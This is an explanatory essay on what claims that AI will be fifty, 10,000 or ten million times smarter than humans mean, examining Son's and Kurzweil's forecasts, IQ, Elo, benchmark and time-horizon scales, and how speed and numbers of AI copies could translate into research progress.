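# How far beyond human level AI could go, and what limits on intelligence would mean for AI timelines

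## What does "fifty times smarter" or "ten million times smarter" claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that requires thought when people do it, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem or planning a journey. *Human-level AI* would be able to do roughly every intellectual task a capable person can. *Superintelligence* would greatly exceed the best human minds in practically every field. Many writers call these artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI), but they do not all put the boundary between the two in the same place, and some use AGI for machines well above human level.

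In the usual account, AI would get from human level to superintelligence through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does part or all of the work of building better AI, which then does that work better. If each round brings a large gain and follows quickly on the last, the result is an *intelligence explosion*, a period of very fast growth in AI ability, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. A *ceiling* would be a level of ability that AI cannot pass, whether because of physics, mathematics, a lack of data, or a method that no longer yields gains. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability.

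People who expect human-level AI disagree about what comes after it. Machines might end up slightly better than us, fifty times smarter, or ten million times smarter, and getting there might take years or centuries. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so fifty is a little under two orders of magnitude and ten million is seven. Neither figure seems to come from a calculation, and they are best read as examples of a modest multiple and an extreme one.

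By late 2026 AI was far better than people at some tasks and unreliable at others. Programs had beaten the best human Go players years before. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped develop itself by debugging training runs, managing deployment and analysing test results, according to *Şeful SoftBank spune că următorul model OpenAI este proiectat de inteligenţa artificială*, a Romanian news report published by Income Magazine that June. OpenAI has also conceded that the industry has not solved alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed. Experts disagree about whether AI with this mix of abilities has reached human level, partly because they define that level differently. In *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish*, an AFP report, Lee and Hotham (2025) wrote that scientists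 thought AGI could arrive within a decade, using AGI to mean AI that outperforms people at most tasks. More than a year earlier, Junichi Miyakawa, who runs SoftBank's telecoms business in Japan, had suggested that AI might already have overtaken human intelligence (SoftBank, 2024).

### Who speaks in multiples, and of what

The most persistent user of such figures is Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese technology and investment group SoftBank. In February 2017 he told a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona that computers would far outstrip people within thirty years. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reports that he predicted an IQ 1,000 times the human average. *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM's Internet of Things Business* (2017), a Reuters story published by Fortune the same day, instead gives a machine IQ of 10,000 and a human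 average of 100, as does Total Telecom (2017). Those figures make the ratio 100, so the thousandfold figure is probably a slip.

In 2017, then, Son multiplied an IQ score, which is odd because IQ ranks a person against other people. Hardware was the quantity he could count. He expected that by 2018 a processor would have more transistors than the human brain has neurons, a number he put at 30 billion. Total Telecom reports that he also expected the number of transistors to be 30 times higher in thirty years. Neither report explains how thirty times as many transistors would lead to a hundred times the IQ.

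By October 2023, Son was instead comparing AI with all of humanity combined. He said in a speech, reported by CNN (2023) via Reuters, that AGI would come within ten years and be ten times more intelligent than the sum of all human intelligence. Less than nine months later, in a letter to shareholders titled *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) wrote that AGI would only equal a human genius, while ASI would be "ten thousand times more intelligent than humans" in about ten years. At the shareholders' meeting, he also forecast AI one to ten times smarter than humans by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035, AI News (2024) reported.

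The claim that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will be 10,000 times smarter than humans has been made with three different baselines. *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth to create artificial superintelligence* (Daniel, 2024) compares ASI with the most intelligent person on the planet. *SoftBank's Son Says Artificial Super Intelligence To Exist By 2035*, a Reuters story that a reader posted on the technology forum Slashdot, compares it with "a human brain", and Miyakawa compares it with the intelligence of humankind. The choice of baseline matters more than the multiple. If people's intelligence could be added together at all, going from one average person to eight billion would be an increase of nearly ten orders of magnitude, while Son's figure is an increase of four.

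The letter doesn't give a unit either. Son does apply the number to something countable when he writes that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. But he doesn't explain why a mind smarter by some factor should reduce accidents by the same factor. One of the Slashdot readers pointed out that Japanese groups large numbers by ten thousand, as English does by the thousand. "Ten thousand times" would then be something like "a thousand times" in English, a way of saying "enormously". This may also explain why ten thousand appears as an IQ score in 2017 and as a multiple in 2024.

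Son has come closest to an explanation by making a comparison with animals. According to Lee and Hotham, he told South Korea's president in December 2025 that the human brain and a goldfish's differ by a factor of 10,000, and that people would be the goldfish compared with AI. Lee and Hotham don't say whether he was counting neurons, as he did in 2017.

He used the 2017 speech to justify the $32 billion he had paid for the chip designer Arm, and the 2024 letter presents Arm's technology as the foundation of ASI. He could still be right about where AI is going, but the figures come from an investor describing his own investments, and he has published no method for checking them.

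Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and researcher at Google, has a method, which measures computing power. In the introduction to his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he predicts that people will merge with AI and gain "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us". He says there only that intelligence will expand so profoundly that the change is hard to comprehend. The book's cover applies the multiple to intelligence itself, which is to be enhanced "a millionfold" by 2045. Kurzweil also makes this claim about intelligence when he talks to journalists, as in an interview that PC Gamer quoted. In an older talk, Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he also gives the date as 2045, but he predicts a billionfold increase in the intelligence of the whole "human machine civilization".

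The date also comes from hardware. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, reconstructs the argument in Kurzweil's 2005 book. The argument starts from the computation that a thousand dollars will buy in the early 2030s, about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the world's yearly spending on computing, which was already above 10¹¹ dollars. Kurzweil then added what AI Impacts calls a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society on a large scale. The hardware part is sound as a multiple, because operations per second per dollar can be counted. Kurzweil reports that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the new book as it had in 2005. Hardly anyone would say that computers became 11,200 times smarter over those years, so a further argument is needed to connect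 operations with intelligence.

Kurzweil's claim also differs from Son's because it is mostly about people with machines joined to their brains, rather than machines that surpass people.

The most precise-looking figure comes from a story in Urban (2015), *The AI Revolution*, a long post on the blog Wait But Why that introduced many readers to the subject. Urban imagines an AI that reaches the understanding of a four-year-old child after decades of work. Within an hour it produces the theory that unites general relativity with quantum mechanics, and ninety minutes after that it is "170,000 times more intelligent than a human". In the same passage, which the blog post *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* reproduces, Urban says we have no word for an IQ of 12,952. That score is about 130 times the human average of 100, while 170,000 times the average would be an IQ of 17 million.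 Urban names no quantity that would give either number. He compares our position to that of a bumblebee faced with Keynesian economics, and I suspect most readers took the numbers only as a way to make the gap vivid.

### Four claims in one sentence

"AI will be 10,000 times smarter than people within ten years" is a short sentence, but a person who says it has committed himself to four things:

1. **Possibility.** A level of ability that far above the human one can exist.
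2. **Multiple.** One can express the distance as a number of times.
3. **Arrival.** AI will actually reach that level.
4. **Date.** It will do so by the stated year.

If AI will reach some level of intelligence by 2035, then it will reach that level at some point, and the level must be possible. So the claim about the date can't be more probable than the claim that AI will ever get there, which can't be more probable than the claim that the level is possible. An argument against the date doesn't refute the other two claims, while an argument that the level is impossible counts against all three. A multiple such as "fifty times smarter" describes the distance between AI and human level, and whether there will be any such distance is a separate question.

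Son's 2024 letter makes all four claims, and so does Kurzweil's prediction of a millionfold increase in intelligence by 2045. The date is the easiest claim to give up, because one can reject it and still accept the other three. Kurzweil recalls that many critics of his 2005 book thought his timeline too optimistic. The scientists Lee and Hotham mention similarly consider superintelligence a long way off.

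Kurzweil adds that other critics argued the transformation he predicted was impossible. The force of that objection depends on how far above human level the supposed limit lies. Anonymous comments carry no authority, but two Slashdot readers discussing Son's forecast had a real disagreement about this. One thought a machine could be smarter than any human has ever been, because evolution has left our brains with so much baggage, but that a superintelligence might not be able to exist, since a network complex enough for the job would bog down. A limit only a little above human level would rule out ten million times smarter, and perhaps fifty, but not human-level AI. The other reader replied that there are limits on how much computation fits into a given space, but no particular reason to think the brain is anywhere near them.

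One can also believe that superintelligence is possible but doubt that current methods will lead to it. A third reader in the same discussion granted that neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind today's AI, might hit such a limit on their own, but thought that combining them with ordinary calculating software and databases would get around it. On this view, the limit applies to neural networks used alone, and intelligence itself has a higher limit or none.

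Whether superintelligence arrives also depends on people's choices. Asianet Newsable's *Masayoshi Son Believes Superintelligence May Arrive Sooner* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. Anthropic did not predict a pause, and it warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. People who want a lasting halt usually think superintelligence is possible, and if they got their way, it would not arrive even though it remained possible.

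Others drop the multiple but keep the rest of the claim, and by 2026 Son often did so too. In the interview behind the Asianet Newsable report, he said that AI models would soon design their own successors, and that the result would be "exponentially smarter than all of us" and was about two years away. "Exponentially" describes a kind of growth without specifying an amount. According to Income Magazine, he also said that his ten-year forecast had been cautious because such predictions shocked his audience, and that he had privately been thinking of four years. In his next letter to shareholders, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (Son, 2026), he wrote that AI will "far surpass human intelligence" but gave no number.

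A forecast in this form is harder to mock and also harder to test. One of the first Slashdot commenters on Son's 10,000 figure wondered what units he was using. Miyakawa came close to admitting the problem when, after giving his own multiples, he said that people would no longer be able to measure intelligence by known methods. Son seems untroubled by it. When the host of a later podcast for the investment firm Blackstone reminded him of the 10,000 figure, he spoke of AI a thousand times smarter, "however you define it". The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 covered the podcast in *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*.

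## Can intelligence be measured in multiples?

Whether "fifty times smarter" means anything depends on the kind of scale used to measure intelligence. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) classified scales by how much one can change their numbers without losing information. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. Geologists rank minerals by hardness on such a scale, and any other rising series of numbers would preserve the ranking. An *interval* scale also has equal units, so one can compare differences, but its zero is arbitrary. A *ratio* scale has equal units and a true zero, and "twice as much" is meaningful only on this kind of scale.

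Temperature can be measured on three kinds of scale. Someone who can only feel that one bath is hotter than another has an ordinal scale. A Celsius thermometer adds equal degrees, so the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30. The steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because in Fahrenheit the ratio is 68 to 50, or 1.36. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, so its ratios are meaningful. The two readings are about 293 and 283 in Kelvin, which makes the warmer one about 3.5% hotter.

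Statisticians have argued about Stevens's scheme for decades. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected to using it as a guide for designing statistical software. Stevens conceded that people often get useful results from averaging ordinal scores, which his rules forbid. But none of this justifies calling one score a multiple of another when the scale's zero is arbitrary, because the ratio then depends partly on where the zero was placed.

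### IQ scores and test percentages

Stevens thought that intelligence tests gave ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and he saw no need to define zero intelligence. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a 1959 version of his table of measurement scales, which lists standard scores (including IQ) under "interval" with a question mark.

To make a modern IQ scale, testers give the same questions to a large sample of people, rank the results and fit the ranks to a bell curve. They set the centre of the curve at 100 and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15. An IQ of 150 is therefore a rank, which about one person in 2,300 reaches. If the testers had chosen 500 and 100 instead, the average person would score 500, and a person with an IQ of 150 would score 833 and look 67% more intelligent than average rather than 50%. If they had set the centre at zero, the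 ratio could not be calculated, because it would mean dividing by zero.

IQ began as a ratio. Early testers divided a child's mental age by his actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who did as well as the average fifteen-year-old scored 150. The extra 50% referred to years of mental age, not to an amount of intelligence. Testers later dropped the formula, which makes little sense for adults.

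The size of the population also limits how high a rank can go. On the modern scale, the most intelligent of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. The machine IQ of 10,000 that Son predicted in 2017 is 660 standard deviations above the average, and no population could be large enough for that score to correspond to a rank.

AI researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored by the share a system gets right. In *General capability* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis reviews the main measures of AI and finds that none of them can show how many times more capable one system is than another. A pupil who gets six out of ten on a maths test scores 50% higher than one who gets four, but that doesn't make the first pupil 50% better at maths. If the teacher adds twenty easy questions that both pupils can answer, the scores become 26 and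 24 out of 30, and the gap shrinks to 8%.

A percentage also can't show how much an improvement matters. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it gets almost everything right, with a machine that attempts scientific breakthroughs, which could change the world even if it rarely succeeded. And a score of 60% can never double, however good later systems become. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the same forum, recommends checking a benchmark's units first, and putting samples of models' work side by side to show how much they have improved.

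### Winning odds

Games allow true multiples. Chess players have *Elo ratings*, which are a disguised form of an older and simpler quantity, the *Bradley-Terry strength*. Each player has a strength, and the odds that one beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times for every time he loses. Zero strength means losing to everybody, and doubling a player's strength doubles his odds against any opponent, so this is a ratio scale. The Elo rating R is the logarithm of the strength, stretched so that 400 points make a factor of ten:

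odds that A beats B = 10^((R_A − R_B) / 400)

A lead of 100 points gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or champions. To convert a multiple into a lead, one takes its base-ten logarithm and multiplies by 400. "Fifty times stronger" is then a lead of about 680 points, "ten million times stronger" is 2,800 points, and Son's factor of 10,000 would be 1,600 points.

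These statements are exact and testable, but they are only about winning. By this measure, a grandmaster rated 2,800 is a thousand times as strong as a club player rated 1,600. Hardly anyone would say he is a thousand times as intelligent, or even that he understands chess a thousand times as well.

One problem is that the multiple depends on the rules of the contest. If one player wins two games for every one he loses to another, his odds of winning a best-of-three match are 20 to 7, or nearly 3 to 1. A longer match would raise his odds further, even though neither player's skill had changed. Luck lowers the stronger player's odds. Lewis notes that the better player wins at tennis more reliably than the better team wins at football, so the same difference in skill could produce a large multiple in one sport and a small one in the other.

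He makes a similar point about hiring. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences as small as 1% will choose her almost every time, so her "odds of beating Bob" will be enormous. An employer who can detect only differences of 50% or more will choose her a little more than half the time.

Measured by the ratio of wins to losses, the best chess programs are almost infinitely stronger than people, because they now practically never lose to one. They do find moves that no human would, but they win mainly because the human sooner or later makes a clear mistake and they don't. Once both sides play perfectly, more intelligence can't improve the odds. Most of the work we want from AI also isn't a contest. A model that outscores another on a coding test 999 times in 1,000 may be only slightly better at writing software.

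### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers have nevertheless tried to get an Elo-like scale out of benchmark scores. The best models get nearly everything right on a typical benchmark within one to three years of its release, as Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* points out, and an old model and a new one have often never taken the same test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to stitch the tests together. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives each model *m* a capability C_m, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and assumes that

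score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. If the slope is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit below it scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. With a steep slope, a small gain in capability brings a large gain in score. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

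The equation uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves each predicted score unchanged. This makes the scale's zero arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too, because the scores also stay the same if all capabilities and difficulties are multiplied by ten and the slopes are divided by ten. Epoch first gave GPT-5 an index of 2.7 and later, after resetting the scale, 150. A model with an index of 300 would therefore not be twice as capable as GPT-5.

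Differences on the index are slightly better justified. If every benchmark had the same slope, a given lead in capability would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every test, just as a lead in Elo does. But the slopes vary, and the method also assumes that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, whether they consist of chess puzzles or science questions. Lewis sees no reason to expect that they all do. The data can't settle this either, because when the index's developers replaced the curve with a straight line cut off at both ends, the fit was practically the same (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864, where 1 would be perfect).

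Their method also suggested that the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was perhaps twice as large as the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many users had felt the opposite. They suggested that either people had grown used to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or the scarce data on old models had skewed the result. Lewis thinks the sizes of the gaps come mostly from the modelling assumptions, and that nobody should have expected them to match what people felt.

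This matters for timelines because the index shows AI progress speeding up in 2024. Many new reasoning benchmarks appeared around the time companies began releasing models trained to reason. Lewis suspects that this change in tests accounts for some of the apparent acceleration, but he calls his evidence far from conclusive. The index's ranking of models is much more reliable than the distances it shows between them.

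### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its *50% time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model succeeds on in half its attempts. Horizons can be compared in multiples because minutes have a true zero. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes, about two and a half times as long.

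The next step, from longer tasks to greater ability, is harder to justify. Lewis works out what follows if we treat minutes of horizon as units of capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 added another 426. By that measure, Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance over Opus 4.5 than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

METR's equation shows where this comes from. If *h* is the model's horizon and *t* the time a person needs for a task, then

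chance of success = σ(α (log h − log t))

This is the ECI equation again, with log *h* in place of capability and log *t* in place of difficulty. Lewis estimates that a model's horizon roughly doubles with every additional 6% of the test tasks it completes. So if the number of completed tasks rises steadily, the horizon in minutes grows exponentially.

Lewis's explanation is that the time people need rises exponentially with the difficulty of the task *for them*. A question from a doctoral exam in mathematics might take a graduate student an afternoon, and an educated outsider working alone from the textbooks perhaps weeks. How long a "two-hour task" takes therefore depends on who does it. METR found something similar when its own engineers did maintenance work on its code about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to provide human timings.

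If he is right, the logarithm of the horizon is a better measure of ability than the horizon itself. He admits that our intuitions could instead be compressing large differences in ability into small ones, as our ears do with loudness. But a large multiple on routine work would still be weak evidence of ability at exceptional work. If an AI could handle tasks a hundred times as long as an ordinary physicist can, we still wouldn't know whether it could have discovered general relativity in 1915.

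### A measure with a maximum

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that is supposed to apply to any agent, whether animal, human or machine. They define the *universal intelligence* of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that gives rewards and that a computer program could produce, such as a game, a maze or a market. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An agent scores high if it does well in many environments, especially simple ones.

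Legg and Hutter's score can't exceed 1, because they admit only environments whose total reward is at most 1, and the mathematics of shortest programs guarantees that the environments' weights add up to no more than 1. Even the best possible agent scores below 1, because some environments look the same at first but reward opposite choices.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can find K for every environment. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, which Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't specify. In principle, though, the score has a true zero (an agent that never collects any reward) and a natural unit, so multiples of it make sense as multiples of expected reward.

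But any measure with a maximum limits the multiples. If a person scores a tenth of the maximum, nothing can score more than ten times higher. An AI could score fifty times higher only if a person scores 2% of the maximum or less, and ten million times higher only if a person scores one ten-millionth or less. Human intelligence could be that far below the maximum, and anyone who claims that an AI could be ten million times better on such a measure has to believe that it is. Nobody has measured a person's score on Legg and Hutter's scale.

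A measure that has a maximum can always be replaced by one that doesn't. Suppose a person solves 10% of the problems in some collection and an AI solves 99.9%. The AI solves about ten times as many problems, but the person fails 900 times as often. The AI's odds of solving a problem are 999 to 1 and the person's are 1 to 9, so the AI is nearly 9,000 times better when measured by odds.

### Exponential on one scale and linear on another

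In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes that researchers often describe the progress of chess programs as linear, because their Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. The same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. It is unclear which description is better, and there may be no right answer. Ord adds that AI could show increasing returns on one fairly natural scale and diminishing returns on another. This is a problem for anyone who takes a flattening curve as evidence that AI is approaching a ceiling, or a steepening one as the start of an intelligence explosion.

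Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. If a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, only more slowly. Ord calls two measures *similar* when unlimited growth in either one implies unlimited growth in the other. Elo ratings and Bradley-Terry strengths are similar in this sense, so switching between them can't create or remove a ceiling.

Other pairs of measures are not similar, and Ord's example is reliability. Engineers often record the *mean time between failures*, the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. A system that gets 90% of its tasks right fails once in ten tasks, and one that gets 99.999999% right fails once in a hundred million. Going from the first level to the second makes a system ten million times better by the engineers' measure, but raises its percentage score by less than ten points. If it ever reaches 100%, the time between failures becomes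 infinite, which only means that the system no longer makes mistakes.

Ord compares this with the first mathematical description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates. He raises the issue because his model of self-improving AI needs some quantity that grows, and he wants to caution people about what it would mean if that quantity shot up to infinity. METR's horizon behaves somewhat like a time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

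Kurzweil himself has described the gap between the two kinds of scale. In 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly asked him for evidence that intelligence was growing exponentially. Kurzweil replied, as quoted in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on Kelly's site The Technium, that AI advances by levels, and that each further level takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. Exponential progress in the inputs therefore adds levels at a steady pace. If each level required ten times as much computation as the last, ten million times the computation would add seven levels. This seems at odds with his prediction of a millionfold increase in intelligence.

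### Is there one thing to measure?

Kelly denies that minds can be ranked by intelligence at all, let alone given numbers. He thinks intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own range, and that different minds combine them differently. If it were a single quantity, we could rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a horse from least to most intelligent, and no one has found a way to do it. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

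He also claims that AI isn't becoming twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. But if there is no measure of smartness, nobody can know whether it is doubling.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the argument more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. This is close to Legg and Hutter's idea, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is any non-arbitrary way to list all the goals and environments and weigh them against each other. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, just as plausible, would give a very different number. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments. That rule is principled, but somebody who cares about curing diseases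 or running a company has no obvious reason to adopt it.

A single number measures intelligence tolerably well among people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Lewis points out that AI models show the same pattern across benchmarks. His explanation is that human brains are much alike, and so are language models. A single scale works less well for comparing people with AI models. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a forum post, gives the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write computer code and dozens of languages but produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this pattern "strange intelligence". They conclude that a blunder no human would make doesn't prove that a system is stupid, nor does a high IQ score prove that it has the abilities that go with a high IQ in people.

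The usual reply is that superintelligence is possible even if intelligence can't be reduced to a single number. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their book about superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that it isn't one. They argue that people still far outdo chimpanzees, though animal intelligence isn't a simple quantity either, and that machines could outdo people in the same way.

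This reply works. If an AI outscores a person in every field, it comes out ahead overall however we weight the fields. If it is ahead in nearly all of them, the person comes out ahead only if we give great weight to the few exceptions. Superintelligence means greatly exceeding the best human minds in practically every field, so we can recognise it by comparing an AI with the best humans field by field.

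If the AI is twice as good in one field and a thousand times as good in another, its overall multiple can be anything between two and a thousand, depending on how the fields are weighted. An overall claim of "at least fifty times" would hold under every weighting only if the AI were at least fifty times as good in each field. That would also require each field to have its own ratio scale, which few fields have.

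Whether AI will ever be ahead in practically every field is a separate, factual question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some strengths as long as human minds and machines differ in design. Kelly expects trade-offs to prevent any one machine from beating us at everything. But a reader of the post about Gemini replied that OpenAI's newer model o3 had just passed the 269-word test. Another reader expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, in which case a single line would be good enough for most purposes. The post's author thought the line would be a poor description even if that happened.

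### Which statements survive

We can still rank abilities without a unit of measurement, at least within a field that has a decent test. For example, we can say that a program plays better chess than any person, or that one model is better at mathematics than its predecessor. We can sometimes rank the sizes of gaps as well. Lewis observes that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and that the second gap is plainly larger, although democracy has no unit.

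Multiples make sense when they apply to something we can count. A machine that did the same work as a person fifty times as fast would get through a working year of 2,000 hours in 40 hours. At ten million times the speed, it would need less than a second. A job that costs $1,000 today would cost $20 at a fiftieth of the price, and a hundredth of a cent at a ten-millionth of the price. A time horizon fifty times as long as that of Opus 4.6 would be about fifteen working weeks. One ten million times as long would be about 60,000 working years, and no one could check that by timing a person.

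Anyone making such a claim has to specify what stays fixed. Speed is only comparable between answers of the same quality, and Lewis points out that people would usually prefer GPT-4's answer after a second to GPT-5's after a year. The same applies to *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A new model that matches an old one with a tenth of the computing power is ten times as efficient, but it wouldn't necessarily be ten times as capable with as much computing power as the old one.

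## In what ways could a machine outthink a person?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises them. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, though it needn't be any faster than us at the things we can do. The first two forms are based on speed and numbers, which we can count. Multipliers such as "fifty times" and "ten million times" mean something different for each form, and may mean nothing for quality superintelligence.

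### Thinking faster

A mind running at fifty times human speed would do a year of human thinking in about a week, and one running at ten million times human speed would do it in about three seconds. Both claims make sense as long as the faster mind has the same thoughts a person would.

The rest of the world would seem slow to a mind that ran much faster than a human one. The three minutes a kettle takes to boil would feel like two and a half hours at fifty times human speed, and like 57 years at ten million times. Bostrom suggests that such a mind could cope partly by being tiny or by living in a virtual world. It would still have to wait for any experiment that has to run in real time.

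Ten million is also the ratio between two hardware speeds. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes a passage from the book in which Bostrom writes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor's clock ticks about 2 billion times. We can't infer from this that an electronic mind would think ten million times as fast as we do, because a clock tick and a neuron firing are not the same amount of work, and a brain has billions of neurons working at once.

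Clock rates alone can't settle how fast a machine would think, because its speed also depends on how many neurons it can update at once. Suppose a machine running at 2 billion ticks a second had to imitate a brain by updating 100 billion neurons 200 times for every second of brain activity. If a single processor updated the neurons one after another, spending one tick on each, it would need 20 trillion ticks to imitate one second of brain activity. That would take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, making it 10,000 times slower than the brain. If every neuron instead had its own circuit, and each circuit finished an update in one tick, the machine would be ten million times faster than the brain at the same clock rate.

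Some steps have to be done in order, even on parallel hardware. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. This is encouraging for building a fast mind, because few steps have to wait for earlier ones. The brain's small number of sequential steps per second also explains why computers so easily beat us at long sums, in which each step depends on the one before.

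Yudkowsky and Soares try to allow for the extra work per neuron in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page on the website for their book. They compare transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire a hundred times a second, and suppose that imitating one firing takes a thousand switches in a row. This lowers the speed ratio from ten million to 10,000, at which a machine would do a year of human thought in 53 minutes. They call the thousand switches an illustration rather than a prediction. The figure covers only the information that a firing carries, not the work of deciding whether the neuron should fire, but they would be surprised if that work took well over a thousand more switches in series. The argument is good evidence that human speed is nowhere near the fastest possible, but we can't conclude from it that anyone will build such a machine,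 or work out what one would cost to run.

Running a mind faster requires more computing power. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, notes that a computer can finish the same computation in a millionth of the time only if it applies a million times the computing power per second. A data centre that could run one mind at fifty times human speed could instead run roughly fifty minds at human speed. The owner has to choose, and one fast mind is usually worth more than fifty at human speed.

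### Adding copies

A million translators can translate a million letters in the time one translator needs for one, because no letter depends on another. Research projects rarely divide so neatly. Some steps have to wait for others, and two teams may unknowingly spend a year on the same idea. Keeping everyone informed also gets harder, because the number of pairs of workers grows much faster than the number of workers, from 1,225 pairs among fifty workers to about 50 trillion among ten million.

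*Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one person, unless they worked out a clever way to divide the search.

Economists who study research describe the losses with an exponent, λ (lambda). A common version of their equation is

growth rate of technology = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

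where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology they have reached, and c is a constant. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is less than 1, some of the extra effort goes to waste, mostly because researchers repeat each other's work, which economists call *stepping on toes*. The other exponent, β, describes how much harder progress becomes as technology advances.

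To find what a given number of copies is worth, one raises that number to the power λ:

| λ | 50 copies progress | 10 million copies progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 times as fast as one | 10,000,000 times as fast as one |
| 3/4 | 19 times | 180,000 times |
| 1/2 | 7 times | 3,200 times |
| 0.2 | 2.2 times | 25 times |

Estimates of λ vary about as much as the rows of this table. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher when economists measured research effort by the number of people doing it, which is the relevant measure for copies of a researcher. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how fast technology might advance once AI does the research, uses 3/4. With ten million copies, using 3/4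 instead of 0.2 makes the rate of progress about 7,000 times higher.

These numbers come from human research, and nobody has observed a field grow ten-million-fold. Even if the exponent is right for the range economists have measured, extending it that far is a guess.

The history of science doesn't settle the value of λ either. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* compared several lists of important discoveries with the number of scientists, and reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He said the total number of advances had not depended on the number of scientists at all. If extra scientists add nothing, λ is close to zero. He blamed organisation, because researchers in a field have limited attention and most papers go unread.

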